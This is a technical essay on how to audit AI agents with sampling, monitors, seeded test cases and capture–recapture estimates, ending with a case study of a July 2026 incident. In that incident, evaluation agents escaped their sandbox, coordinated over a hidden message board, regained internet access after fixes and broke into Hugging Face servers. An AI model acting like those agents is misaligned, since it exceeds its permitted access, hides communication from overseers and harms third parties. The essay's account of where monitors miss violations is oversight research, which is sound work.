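The whole team would need about 75 days to do the 30,000 reviews that give a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. About 75 violations would occur in that time, and the sample would include three of them on average.

A fairly large test can miss even a much more common event. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI research agents, gives the example of an event that happens in 1% of runs. This event has a 38% chance of never appearing in 96 independent runs.

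### Common faults and trends

Random samples work much better for common faults. Suppose the company's agents skip a required test in 5% of sessions. A day's 400 reviews would find about 20 such sessions, and the estimated share would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. If the share rose to 10%, the next day's sample would usually make that obvious.

A similar change in the violation rate would be very hard to detect. If violations went from one a day to two, the team would find about four in 100 days of samples before the change and about eight in 100 days after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over a year at one violation a day, the team would read about 15 of the company's 365 violations. That is enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of about two, but nobody would read the other 350.

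Managers who check a running figure every day can also mislead themselves, because an ordinary 95% confidence interval is designed for one look at the data. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated 200 streams of agent results and recalculated the interval after every episode, up to 3,000. The interval contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of streams. A method designed for continuous checking did so in 99.5%, although its intervals were wider. The company should use such a method or decide in advance when it will look.

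### Actions, sessions and accounts

The company could sample single actions instead of whole sessions. Reading 4% of its 2 million daily actions would cover 80,000, as many as 400 full sessions contain. But suppose an agent opens a file that contains a colleague's password and uses the password 70 actions later. The agent may have needed the file for its task, and the login may look normal if the reviewer doesn't know where the password came from. A reviewer has to see both actions to recognise the violation.

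If a company samples 4% of actions independently, the chance of selecting both actions in a two-action violation is 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%. If it samples 4% of sessions and reads each in full, the chance of seeing both actions is 4%, or 25 times as high, provided they occur in the same session. For a violation made up of three actions in one session, the chances are 0.0064% when sampling actions and 4% when sampling sessions.

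Sampling single actions has an advantage when one action is enough to reveal a fault. Actions in the same session tend to resemble each other, so 200 actions from one session are less informative than 200 from different sessions. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of actions read per session and ρ is the correlation between them. With 200 actions per session and a correlation of 0.05, D is about 11. The 80,000 actions in 400 sessions would then be about as informative as 7,300 actions chosen independently. In practice, reviewers would also have to read around each isolated action to understand it, which would use up some of the advantage.

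Ignoring the resemblance between tasks from the same repository can make equally good systems appear different. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good AI systems on tasks from 40 software repositories, with ten tasks from each. They found at least one false difference between systems in 18.8% of simulations when they treated all 400 tasks as independent, and in 3.5% when they took account of which repository each task came from.

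Agents can also spread a violation over several sessions. If a violation spans two sessions and the company samples sessions independently, its chance of reading both is again 0.16%. The company could instead pick accounts or projects at random and read everything their agents did that day, but it would then cover fewer accounts, and its results would vary more from day to day.

### Stratified and risk-weighted sampling

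With a purely random sample, reviewers spend most of their time on sessions in which little could go wrong. Suppose 500 of the company's 10,000 daily sessions can reach customer data, and 80% of violations occur in those 500. A random sample of 400 sessions would include only about 20 of the 500.

In stratified sampling, the company divides its sessions into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. If reviewers read 300 of the 500 sessions with customer data and 100 of the 9,500 others, their chance of reading any given violation is

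0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 1.05% ≈ 48%.

That is 12 times the 4% from random sampling, with no extra reviewers. The improvement depends on the company being right about where violations occur. If violations were equally common in both groups, the chance would be 4%, and if they all occurred in the other 9,500 sessions, it would be about 1%.

Risky sessions are now heavily overrepresented in the sample, but the company can correct for this by weighting the results. The reviewers might also record how many sessions skipped a required test.

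| Sessions | Total | Reviewed | Skipped the test | Weight of each | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With customer data | 500 | 300 | 30 | 1.67 | 50 |
| Without customer data | 9,500 | 100 | 2 | 95 | 190 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 32 | | 240 |

The raw sample suggests that 32 of 400 sessions, or 8%, skipped the test. The weighted estimate is 240 of 10,000, or 2.4%. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimate,

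T = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum covers the sampled sessions, yᵢ is 1 if session i has the fault and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the chance that the session had of entering the sample. A faulty session enters with probability πᵢ and adds 1/πᵢ when it does, so its average contribution is exactly 1. The estimate is therefore correct on average, however strongly the company favours risky sessions.

This works only if the company knows every πᵢ and none of them is zero. If it never sampled sessions without customer data, the estimate would leave out their faults. The company should also keep sessions that a reviewer opened on a hunch out of the weighted sample, because nobody knows what chance they had of selection.

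Bodkin and colleagues recommend a similar separation. They would have auditors choose most audits by judgement, based on signs of risk, but select some at random or by strata to track trends. Auditors could drop an audit chosen by judgement if a first look was reassuring, but they would have to carry out every audit selected by sampling, because otherwise the sample would no longer show how common failures were.

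### A few large weights

In the table, two sessions account for 190 of the estimated 240. If the reviewers had happened to find one such session instead of two, the estimate would have been 145, and with three it would have been 335. The weights keep the estimate correct on average but make it vary widely from sample to sample.

When violations are rare, the daily estimate jumps too much to be useful. One violation among the 100 reviewed sessions without customer data would add 95 to the day's estimated total, but on most days reviewers would find none and these sessions would add nothing. The estimate would be reliable only after many months.

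One remedy is the Hájek estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights in the sample instead of the known number of sessions. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) used it in its experiments to reduce variation, despite its small bias. It makes no difference in the table, where the weights already add up to 10,000, but it can help when software selects each session independently and the sample size varies.

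A monitor's scores can also steady the estimate. Let mᵢ be the monitor's predicted probability that session i has the fault, let Rᵢ be 1 if a person reviewed the session and 0 if not, and let N be the number of sessions. The estimated share of faulty sessions is

(1/N) Σ [mᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(yᵢ − mᵢ)].

The first term uses the monitor's prediction for every session, and the second uses human reviews to correct the monitor's errors. The estimate is unbiased even if the monitor is poor, but a better monitor reduces its variation more. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines AI judgements with human audits in a similar way, without assuming that the AI judges are accurate or independent.

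Ameur and colleagues tested this approach on partly artificial data from four agents, and its largest bias was below 0.3 percentage points. A common alternative, which corrects an AI judge's verdicts using error rates measured once in advance, was biased by up to 24.5 points. But the method helps little with violations that the monitor misses. If the monitor gives a violation a score of zero and the session had a 1 in 95 chance of review, finding it still adds 95 to the estimated total.

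Risk weighting may add little when the aim is only to measure how common something is. Neyman allocation, the best method in theory, samples most heavily where the outcome is least certain. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested it by grouping GPT-5.5's answers to a standard exam by the model's stated confidence. With 200 human checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.41 percentage points under Neyman allocation, 2.46 under a proportional sample, in which each group's share of the checks matched its size, and 4.56 when every group got the same number of checks. The company would therefore gain most from risk weighting when it wants to find violations, and could measure common faults almost as well with a proportional sample.

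### Acceptance sampling

Sometimes an organisation only needs to decide whether a batch of work is good enough. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, developed a procedure for this in the Bell telephone system. An inspector examines a random sample from a batch of parts and accepts the batch if the number of defects is no higher than a set limit. Otherwise, the inspector examines all the remaining parts.

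The buyer chooses a tolerance, which is the largest acceptable share of defects, and a consumer's risk, which is the chance of accepting a lot exactly at that tolerance. In Dodge and Romig's example, lots contain 1,000 parts, the tolerance is 5%, the consumer's risk is 10%, and 1% of parts are normally defective. The plan that needs the least inspection on average is to examine 130 parts and accept the lot if at most three are defective. Inspectors then examine an average of 164 parts per lot, including the lots that need full inspection.

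Requiring a sample to have no defects can increase the inspection work. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, compared plans for lots of 1,000 with a 3% tolerance and a normal defect rate of 0.45%. Examining 75 parts and allowing no defects gives the buyer the same protection as examining 170 and allowing two. But the first plan sends 29% of normal lots to full inspection, so inspectors examine 340 parts per lot on average, compared with 205 under the second.

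The hypothetical company could use the 1929 plan for unmerged code changes written by its agents. From each lot of 1,000 changes, reviewers would read 130 and approve the whole lot if no more than three lacked a required test. Reading the sample would take 26 hours at 12 minutes per change. A lot that failed would take 200 hours to read in full, or two and a half days of the whole team's time. The team responsible for the agents would then have a strong reason to fix the cause, as Dodge and Romig intended for manufacturers. They also advised against mixing batches likely to differ in quality, so the company should not put prototypes and payroll software in the same lot.

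Acceptance sampling is impractical for finding the company's serious violations. If a lot is one day's 10,000 sessions and contains one violation, reviewers would have to read 9,000 sessions to have a 90% chance of finding it. The method also allows some defects through, and Dodge and Romig warned in 1941 that it might not be suitable for vital characteristics. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, part of the American standards agency's statistics handbook, stresses that the method's main purpose is to decide whether to accept a lot, not to measure its quality.

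### The inspection game

Reviews may also prevent violations if potential violators expect them. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. Suppose a violator gains g if nobody notices and loses L if caught, and let q be the chance of inspection. The average payoff from a violation is

(1 − q)g − qL.

This is zero or less when q is at least g/(g + L). If a purely self-interested employee would gain $100 by ignoring a rule and lose $900 if caught, a 10% chance of inspection is enough to deter them. At the company's 4%, the loss would have to be at least 24 times the gain for deterrence.

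It is unclear what L would be for an AI agent, which has no salary or reputation to lose in the ordinary sense. If a reviewer finds a violation the next morning, the session is already over, and other sessions are still running on the same unchanged model.

Training provides the closest equivalent to a penalty. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, modelled a "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that decides whether to check the answers. The solver receives a reward r₁ if its answer is good or nobody checks it, and a lower reward r₀ if an audit finds a bad one. Bad answers also bring an extra reward Ω, because ordinary training can favour an answer that sounds convincing. They stop being worthwhile when the chance of an audit is at least

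Ω/(r₁ − r₀).

This has the same form as g/(g + L). With a 4% chance of an audit, the gap between the two rewards would have to be at least 25 times Ω. Agarwal and colleagues say that an "incentive" here means only that training makes a behaviour more likely, so the model does not have to think about rewards. Deterrence in this sense affects later versions of the model, after training has changed it.

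Larger penalties can also weaken auditing. In this model, if the solver behaves well because penalties are high, the auditor has less reason to check. At the balance point between the two, raising the solver's penalty reduces how often the auditor checks but leaves the share of bad answers unchanged. A company that keeps its review rate constant avoids this problem. Agarwal and colleagues instead adjusted the rewards during training, and reduced false answers in programming tasks by up to 52% with a small model. This result concerns false answers, so it provides little evidence about whether a deployed agent will respect limits on its access. Training also penalises only the violations that auditors recognise, so it may favour the ones they overlook.

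An agent might also change its behaviour during a session because it has read that someone may check its work. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models this possibility mathematically, based on the July 2026 Hugging Face incident. According to the paper, agents that saw others attack for days without consequences would come to think detection less likely, so deterrence would fade unless some attacks were detected and other agents could see it. In the model, preventing agents from reaching the record they are after works whatever they believe. This theoretical result does not show how real agents respond to the threat of review, but it is a good reason to prefer access limits over warnings.

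Random reviews could deter the people who give agents their instructions and permissions, even if the reviews had no effect on the agents. An engineer who tells an agent to use a colleague's password can lose their job, and a manager whose agents repeatedly fail reviews can lose permission to run them.

### When reviewers miss what they read

All these figures become worse once reviewers can overlook a violation. Let d be the chance that a reviewer recognises a violation in a session they read. The chance that n reviews reveal at least one becomes

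1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ,

and the upper limit after n clean reviews rises to about 3/(nd). The table uses two recognition rates from the earlier section on human judgement, about 70% from a visual search experiment and about 14% from Anthropic's study of permission prompts. Neither comes from trained reviewers reading session logs.

| | d = 100% | d = 70% | d = 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit after 400 clean reviews | 0.75% | 1.1% | 5.4% |
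| Reviews for a 95% chance of recognising a violation | 30,000 | 43,000 | 214,000 |
| Days of the whole team's work | 75 | 107 | 536 |
| Loss needed to deter a violation, as a multiple of the gain | 24 | 35 | 178 |

Acceptance sampling also offers less protection when inspectors miss defects. Dodge and Romig's 1941 tables assume that they never do. If inspectors recognised only 70% of defects, the 1929 plan's chance of accepting a lot in which 5% of items are defective would rise from 10% to about a third.

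A second reader could help, but less than reading more sessions would. If two readers each recognise 70% of violations independently, together they catch 91%. Reading 200 sessions twice would then equal 182 perfect reviews, while reading 400 sessions once would equal 280. Second readings make more sense when reviewers have already read every session in a small, risky group.

Repeating an audit helps less if the auditor misses the same kinds of problem every time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks eight of an organisation's 20 controls each year and recognises 80% of the faults in them. The chance of catching a given fault is 32% in one year and 69% over three. That calculation assumes that misses are independent from year to year. If the auditor always recognised the same 80% of faults and never the rest, the three-year figure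 would be 63%, and no number of audits could raise the chance above 80%. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), which works out the best audit policies against strategic opponents, leaves imperfect verification as an open problem.

Reviewers can also report violations in harmless sessions. If they did this in one harmless session in 1,000, the company's daily sample would produce an average of 0.4 false reports and 0.04 real ones. A colleague should therefore check every reported violation before the company counts it, which would take little time because there would be so few.

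For common faults, the company can correct the overall rate instead. If reviewers recognise a share r of faulty sessions and wrongly mark a share f of sound ones, the true rate is

(observed rate − f)/(r − f).

With an observed rate of 8%, r of 70% and f of 3%, the corrected rate is about 7.5%. But r may vary with the kind of session. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis in which three AI judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. If people also do worse on long records, the company should plant its test cases in sessions as long as the ones its reviewers normally read. A recognition rate measured on short sessions would be too high, which would make the corrected fault rate too low.

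## Sampling compared with automated checks on everything

If reviewers at the hypothetical company spend 80 hours reading 400 random sessions, they have a 4% chance of reading the day's one violation. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a 90% chance of flagging it, and reviewers can read the roughly 101 flagged sessions in 20 hours. The monitor is better at catching rare violations of a kind it can recognise, but random reading has other advantages.

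| | People read 400 random sessions | A monitor scores everything and people read what it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | People read 4% of sessions | Software scores every session and people read about 1% |
| Chance that the daily violation reaches a reviewer | 4% | 90% |
| Delay | Hours, usually after the session has ended | Minutes, or none if the check blocks the action |
| Cost | 80 reviewer hours | 20 reviewer hours plus computing |
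| Unforeseen harms | A reviewer may recognise one that is in the sample | The monitor may give it a low score every time |
| Estimate of how common a fault is | Unbiased, apart from reviewers' own mistakes | Biased unless someone measures the monitor's errors |

Reading time also grows differently under the two methods. If the company ran 100,000 sessions a day, the monitor would flag about 1,000 of them, which reviewers would need 200 hours to read. A random sample of 400 would still take 80 hours and would measure the rate of a common fault just as precisely, but the chance of reading any particular violation would fall to 0.4%.

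*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) shows how badly an automated check can do on faults its designers did not anticipate. The researchers studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but a person who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, a language model that rated quality noted a possible bug in 125, but nobody had connected its ratings to the gate. The results come from one agent, and the test conversations overrepresented difficult cases, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be lower. Still, reading even a few of these conversations would have shown that the gate was not working.

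### Why random checks do not reveal the misses

The company's monitor misses about 36 violations a year. Reviewers could look for them by reading a random sample of the sessions it clears. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) describes a content filter's misses in terms of how common violations are among the items the filter passed. It also shows that the rarer these violations are, the larger the sample has to be.

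About one in 99,000 of the company's cleared sessions contains a violation. By the rule of three, reviewers would need to read about 300,000 of these sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. At 50 a day, that would take 16 years, or 23 if reviewers recognise only 70% of the violations they read. Even if the team spent all its remaining time on cleared sessions, which would allow about 300 reviews a day, it would need almost three years. The company would probably have replaced both its agents and its monitor by then.

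Finding no missed violations would not be very reassuring either. After a year of reading 50 cleared sessions a day, or 18,250 in total, the team would have an 83% chance of having found nothing. That result would be compatible with up to 1.6 missed violations a day. Since the monitor catches 0.9 a day, its recall could be as low as 36%. If the team did find one missed violation, it would estimate about 200 a year, more than five times the true number.

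### Sampling just below the threshold

Reviewers can find misses faster if they look where misses are most likely. Suppose half of the monitor's misses are among the 100 sessions a day that score just below its threshold. If reviewers read 50 of those 100 each day, they would find a missed violation about every 40 days. If they read 50 cleared sessions a day chosen at random, they would find one about every five and a half years.

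*On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) uses the same idea, with weights like those in the previous section, to count a classifier's rare false positives. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) also uses a classifier's scores to choose what people label, which gives a more precise estimate from the same number of labels.

The method works only if the sessions the monitor misses score just below its alert threshold. If an agent's login with a colleague's password looks ordinary, the monitor may score it close to zero, and reviewers who read only borderline sessions will never see it.

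### Seeded test cases

Measuring recall takes many known violations. In an example from Jarmak, an ordinary sample of 100 items contains two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The company can avoid this problem by planting violations. If it plants 100 and the monitor catches 90, the monitor's recall on violations of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. This test takes no reviewer time, although someone has to write the cases.

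Airports have the most experience with this method. Their software adds stored X-ray images of weapons and bombs to the scans of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4%. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns immediately whether the software added it.

In 2025 Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport (*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*). They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences in skill rather than chance. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than one in ten.

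A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a rough division into stronger and weaker screeners. For decisions about individuals, such as who needs retraining, Buser and colleagues cite advice to aim for at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. If a test with reliability r₁ becomes k times as long, its reliability becomes

r₂ = kr₁ / (1 + (k − 1)r₁).

A screener who starts from 0.7 at 100 images would need about 170 images to reach 0.8 and 390 to reach 0.9. A reviewer at the company who read two planted sessions a day would reach 100 in ten working weeks and 390 in about nine months.

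Scores on planted images also predicted how screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. This is evidence that planted cases measure the ability to detect real threats. But an earlier study cited by Buser and colleagues found only a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

Planted cases can also be too easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. After adjusting for how they had chosen the images, they found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners at that airport detected 88% of planted images. If they caught every unrealistic image, they caught only 82% of the realistic ones.

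The company could make the same mistake by planting violations that are more blatant than real ones. It should base its cases on real incidents where it can, and have someone who did not design the monitor write the others. The scores of the planted cases that the monitor misses also show whether misses tend to fall just below the threshold. But planted cases cannot measure recall for a harm that nobody has thought of.

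### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Once the company knows its monitor's error rates, it can correct the monitor's counts. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let p be the true share of sessions with a fault, r the monitor's recall and f its false positive rate. The share that the monitor flags is

a = rp + f(1 − p).

Solving for p gives

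p = (a − f)/(r − f).

This is the formula that the previous section applied to reviewers' mistakes, and it works well for common faults.

When violations are rare, the result depends almost entirely on f. The company's monitor flags 1.009% of sessions, and with f at exactly 1% the formula correctly gives one violation a day. If the company believes f is 1% but it is really 1.1%, the formula gives 12 violations a day. If f is really 0.9%, it gives about minus 10. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative results with zero, but the estimate is still uninformative. To tell one violation a day from two, the company would have to measure f on nearly 5 million harmless sessions.

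The formula also fails if a check flags nothing. The gate that Zhang and colleagues studied flagged no failures, so *a* was zero and no correction could recover the defects that people had found.

A monitor's error rates can also change with the model it checks. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested an AI judge on two models' answers to biology questions. The difference r − f was about 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Because the formula divides by this difference, any error in the numerator has about four times as much effect for the second model. Using the same error rates for both models could even make the less accurate one appear better. The company should therefore remeasure its monitor's error rates whenever it changes the model behind its agents.

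### Prediction-powered inference

Another method uses machine labels on everything and human labels on a random sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average as

(1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xⱼ) − Yⱼ).

The first term is the average machine label on N items that nobody has checked. The second is the machine's average error on n items that people have labelled, where f(Xⱼ) is the machine's label and Yⱼ is the human label. Subtracting this error removes the machine's bias, whatever the cause. This formula is related to, but simpler than, the previous section's formula for combining a monitor's scores with human reviews.

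Suppose reviewers check 400 random sessions and find skipped tests in 36, or 9%. An automated check flagged 52 of the same sessions, or 13%, so it overstates the rate by four points. It flags 12% of the other 9,600 sessions, and subtracting four points gives an estimate of 8%. This is lower than the reviewers' 9% because the method adjusts for the sample having a larger share of flagged sessions than the rest.

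If the check was right about 34 of the 52 sessions it flagged, the margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the human sample alone. Reviewers would have to read about 620 sessions to get the same precision without the machine labels.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on six scientific problems, where it needed 15% to 60% fewer human labels. For example, showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 labels instead of 449. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a tuned version that gives the machine labels less weight when they are poor. With the right weight, it is at least as precise as the human sample alone.

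The guarantee depends on how people choose and label the sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) found that confidence intervals became too narrow when researchers reused the machine's training data. Every method tested was biased when the answer itself affected whether an item was labelled. This bias could arise at the company if reviewers skipped the sessions that were hardest to follow and those sessions contained more faults.

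The method does not help count the company's violations. A random sample of 400 would include about four false alarms but hardly ever a violation, and the estimate would have a margin of error of about 100 violations a day when the true number is one.

### Capture–recapture

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and later checking how many in a second catch have marks. The same idea works with two ways of finding violations. If one finds n₁, the other finds n₂ and m appear in both, the estimated total is

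N = n₁n₂/m.

Suppose the company's monitor finds 90 violations and staff independently report 20, of which the monitor also found 18. The monitor's recall then appears to be 90%. If that holds for all violations, the total is 90/0.9, or 100. The two sources found 92 between them, which leaves about eight undetected. With only 20 staff reports, recall could plausibly be from 70% to 97%, so the total could be between 93 and 129.

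The estimate also assumes the two sources are independent. Suppose there are 200 violations, 100 obvious and 100 subtle. Of the obvious ones, the monitor catches 90 and staff report 20, but neither source detects any of the subtle ones. The formula still gives an estimate of 100 violations, so the monitor's recall appears to be 90% when it is actually 45%.

Real estimates have been wrong by similar amounts. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) describes how, in 1998, Lawrence and Giles estimated the size of the web from the overlap between search engines. They recognised that their figure was a lower bound, since pages that one engine finds are easier for others to find. A later analysis that allowed for this gave a total about 2.5 times as large.

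OpenAI's claim about its internal coding monitor fits this pattern. According to Tarre, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. In the formula, m then equals n₂, so N equals n₁ and the monitor appears to have missed nothing. The result would be the same whether employees had reported five problems or 500, and the report doesn't include the number.

If employees report five problems and the monitor flagged all of them, it could still miss up to 45% of similar problems, at the 95% confidence level. With 20 reports the limit is 14%, and with 100 it is 3%. But employees report only what they notice, so these limits don't apply to problems they are unlikely to notice, such as an agent reading a file it should not have opened.

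### A second, different detector

A second detector can find some of the first one's misses directly. Suppose the company adds software that has 60% recall and a 1% false positive rate and looks for unusual logins in its account logs. If its misses are independent of the monitor's, it would catch about 22 of the 36 violations that the monitor misses each year. Reviewers would have to read about 100 more sessions a day, but each would be about 60 times as likely to contain a missed violation as a random cleared session.

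A second detector adds less when its design is similar to the first one's. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compares programs that detect AI-written text. Two from the same developer tended to miss the same texts, with a correlation of 0.43 on one test set. The newer program missed 36% of the texts that the older one had missed, but only 4% of those the older one had caught.

This would also distort a capture–recapture estimate. If the older program missed 10% of all AI-written texts, the newer one would miss 7.2% of them (0.1 × 36% + 0.9 × 4%). Testing the newer program only on texts that the older one had caught would give a miss rate of 4%.

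Human reviewers are not fully independent either. Zhang and colleagues had two people separately label 80 conversations with the ordering agent. One flagged 15 and the other nine, with eight in common, so the formula gives a total of about 17, only one more than the 16 they found together. But both read the same transcripts, so they could both have missed a defect that was hard to see in the text.

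### Financial auditing and particle physics

Financial auditors combine full checks with samples. Software can compare every payment a client made with an order and a delivery record, and list those that don't match. An auditor still has to examine documents or contact customers to find out whether a transaction took place, and normally does this for a sample. A forged invoice with a matching forged order would pass the automated comparison, and a debt that nobody recorded would not be in the data. Auditing standards also distinguish random or otherwise representative samples from items picked because they look risky. Auditors may not project results from the risky items onto the remaining transactions. Likewise, the company should not use its flagged sessions to estimate how common violations are among the others.

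Particle physicists have gone further in measuring what their filters miss. At the Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second, too often for the experiments to store every event. A filter called a trigger keeps a tiny fraction of events and permanently discards the rest. The experiments also keep a small random share of events, whether or not they pass the trigger, so physicists can check what it would have rejected.

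Random events contain too few rare particles to measure the trigger's recall for them, and the company has the same problem. Physicists therefore also use common events that resemble the rare ones. For example, a Z boson can decay into two muons. If one muon caused the trigger to keep the event, physicists can test whether the trigger also detected the other. They also use simulated collisions, which serve much the same purpose as seeded test cases.

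The company could apply this idea to its account logs, which may contain hundreds of logins in which an agent used someone else's credential with permission. Engineers could check how many of those the monitor had identified as use of another person's credential. This would measure an important part of the monitor's performance on real data, but not whether it can tell permitted from forbidden use.

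### Dividing the review budget

The company's ten reviewers have a combined 80 hours a day. The table shows one way to divide those hours, assuming the second detector performs as described above and half of the monitor's misses fall just below its threshold.

| Use of time | Sessions a day | Hours a day | Violations reached a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions that the monitor flags | 101 | 20 | 329 |
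| Further sessions that a second detector flags | 99 | 20 | 22 |
| Sessions just below the monitor's threshold | 30 | 6 | 2 |
| Random sessions from the remainder | 50 | 10 | Fewer than 1 |
| Seeded test cases | 20 | 4 | None |
| Time kept free for bursts of alerts | | 20 | |

Reviewers would never see about 12 violations a year. The 50 random reviews catch almost no additional violations, but they are the only part of the plan that covers every kind of session without relying on a detector. Within a week, they would probably reveal an unforeseen fault that affected 1% of sessions. They also provide the human labels that prediction-powered inference requires.

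The plan assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they recognise only 70%, they will miss about 106 violations a year, far more than the monitor misses. The company should then consider dropping the second detector and having another person read each session that the monitor flags. This would take the same 20 hours and, if the two readers' mistakes are independent, catch 69 more violations a year, compared with 15 for the second detector.

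More generally, let d be the share of violations that a reviewer recognises. A second reading catches 0.9 × d(1 − d) more violations a day, and the second detector catches 0.06 × d more. The second reading is better unless d is above about 93%. The company can use its seeded test cases to find out whether d is that high, so it should run those first and then decide how to spend the rest of the budget.

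The division also depends on the monitor's false positive rate. At 3%, reading the flagged sessions would take about 60 hours. That would leave only 20 of the 40 hours needed for the other checks, so the company would have to cut them by half even if it used all its spare reviewing time. The plan also treats all violations as equally serious. If a few agents can reach customer data, reviewers should read more of those agents' sessions, even if the monitor clears them.

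The rarity of violations affects the random reviews most. If 100 sessions a day contained violations instead of one, 50 random reviews of cleared sessions would turn up about 19 missed violations a year. The company could then estimate its monitor's recall from real cases and rely much less on planted ones.

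## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident: which alerts fired and what was done

In July 2026, OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents escaped their test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were responsible, although some of its staff had seen warning signs since late May.

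The sequence below comes from OpenAI's technical report. The last column is an interpretation of it.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and disallowed internet access | OpenAI describes no response | Coverage and interpretation |
| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym evaluation | Advised that stopping it was not required | Interpretation |
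| 5 July | An alert after an outage, which led them to an administrator-level compromise | Fixed the flaws and resumed evaluations on 7 July | Grouping |
| 8–13 July | No alert that OpenAI reports | Nothing | Coverage |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | Asked whether OpenAI's data was affected | Grouping |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping evaluations five and a half hours later | Speed of response |

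### Late May: one team's observation

Agents had been leaving each other messages on the Artifactory server since 12 May. By 26 May, some had used the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of disallowed internet access. OpenAI mentions no automated alert, and its reasoning monitors did not yet focus on research workloads like these.

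OpenAI does not say what the team concluded or whom it told. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that the company knew in late May that its models were exploiting a flaw to get online, but the technical report establishes only that one team saw the access. That team may not have understood how the agents were getting out, and the people who could have halted the work may never have heard about it.

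### 27 June: a correct alert and a decision to continue

On 27 June a security tool detected a port sweep, a scan for machines and services that accept connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The alert was correct and the investigation uncovered much of what mattered, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped.

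OpenAI does not explain their reasoning. One plausible explanation is that the evaluation asked agents to hack, so a network scan looked like part of the assignment. The scan may have been typical of the task, but the agents did not have permission to attack the network around them. Anthropic's auto mode classifier also had trouble telling what an action looks like from what the user has authorised.

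The responders also appear to have missed a worse breach, in which agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the previous evening and created two accounts there. OpenAI does not describe responders finding evidence of an unauthorised account until 5 July.

Staff considered stopping the evaluation and judged that they did not need to. Nothing in the report suggests that they wanted to stop it but lacked the authority.

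### 5 July: a repair that left the cause in place

The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found the compromise. They took the server offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the vulnerable routes and removed the login that many workloads shared.

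The response was fairly quick, so a lack of authority to stop was not the problem here either. But according to OpenAI, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Other staff had identified the board eight days earlier. Without that information, the leaders could reasonably conclude they had a faulty server to repair. The observations from May and June would have pointed to a problem with the agents themselves, which kept looking for ways out and telling each other what they found.

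Ordinary alert-grouping software might not have connected the three signals, which came from a team's observation, a network scan and an outage over almost six weeks. Grouping alerts by type and time would have kept them apart. Grouping by target would have worked better, since all three involved Artifactory, but it would also have put alerts from the many harmless workloads that used the same server into the same case.

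Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. Repairing the server could not remove what the model had learned. OpenAI notes that these agents had trained while the earlier board and internet access existed.

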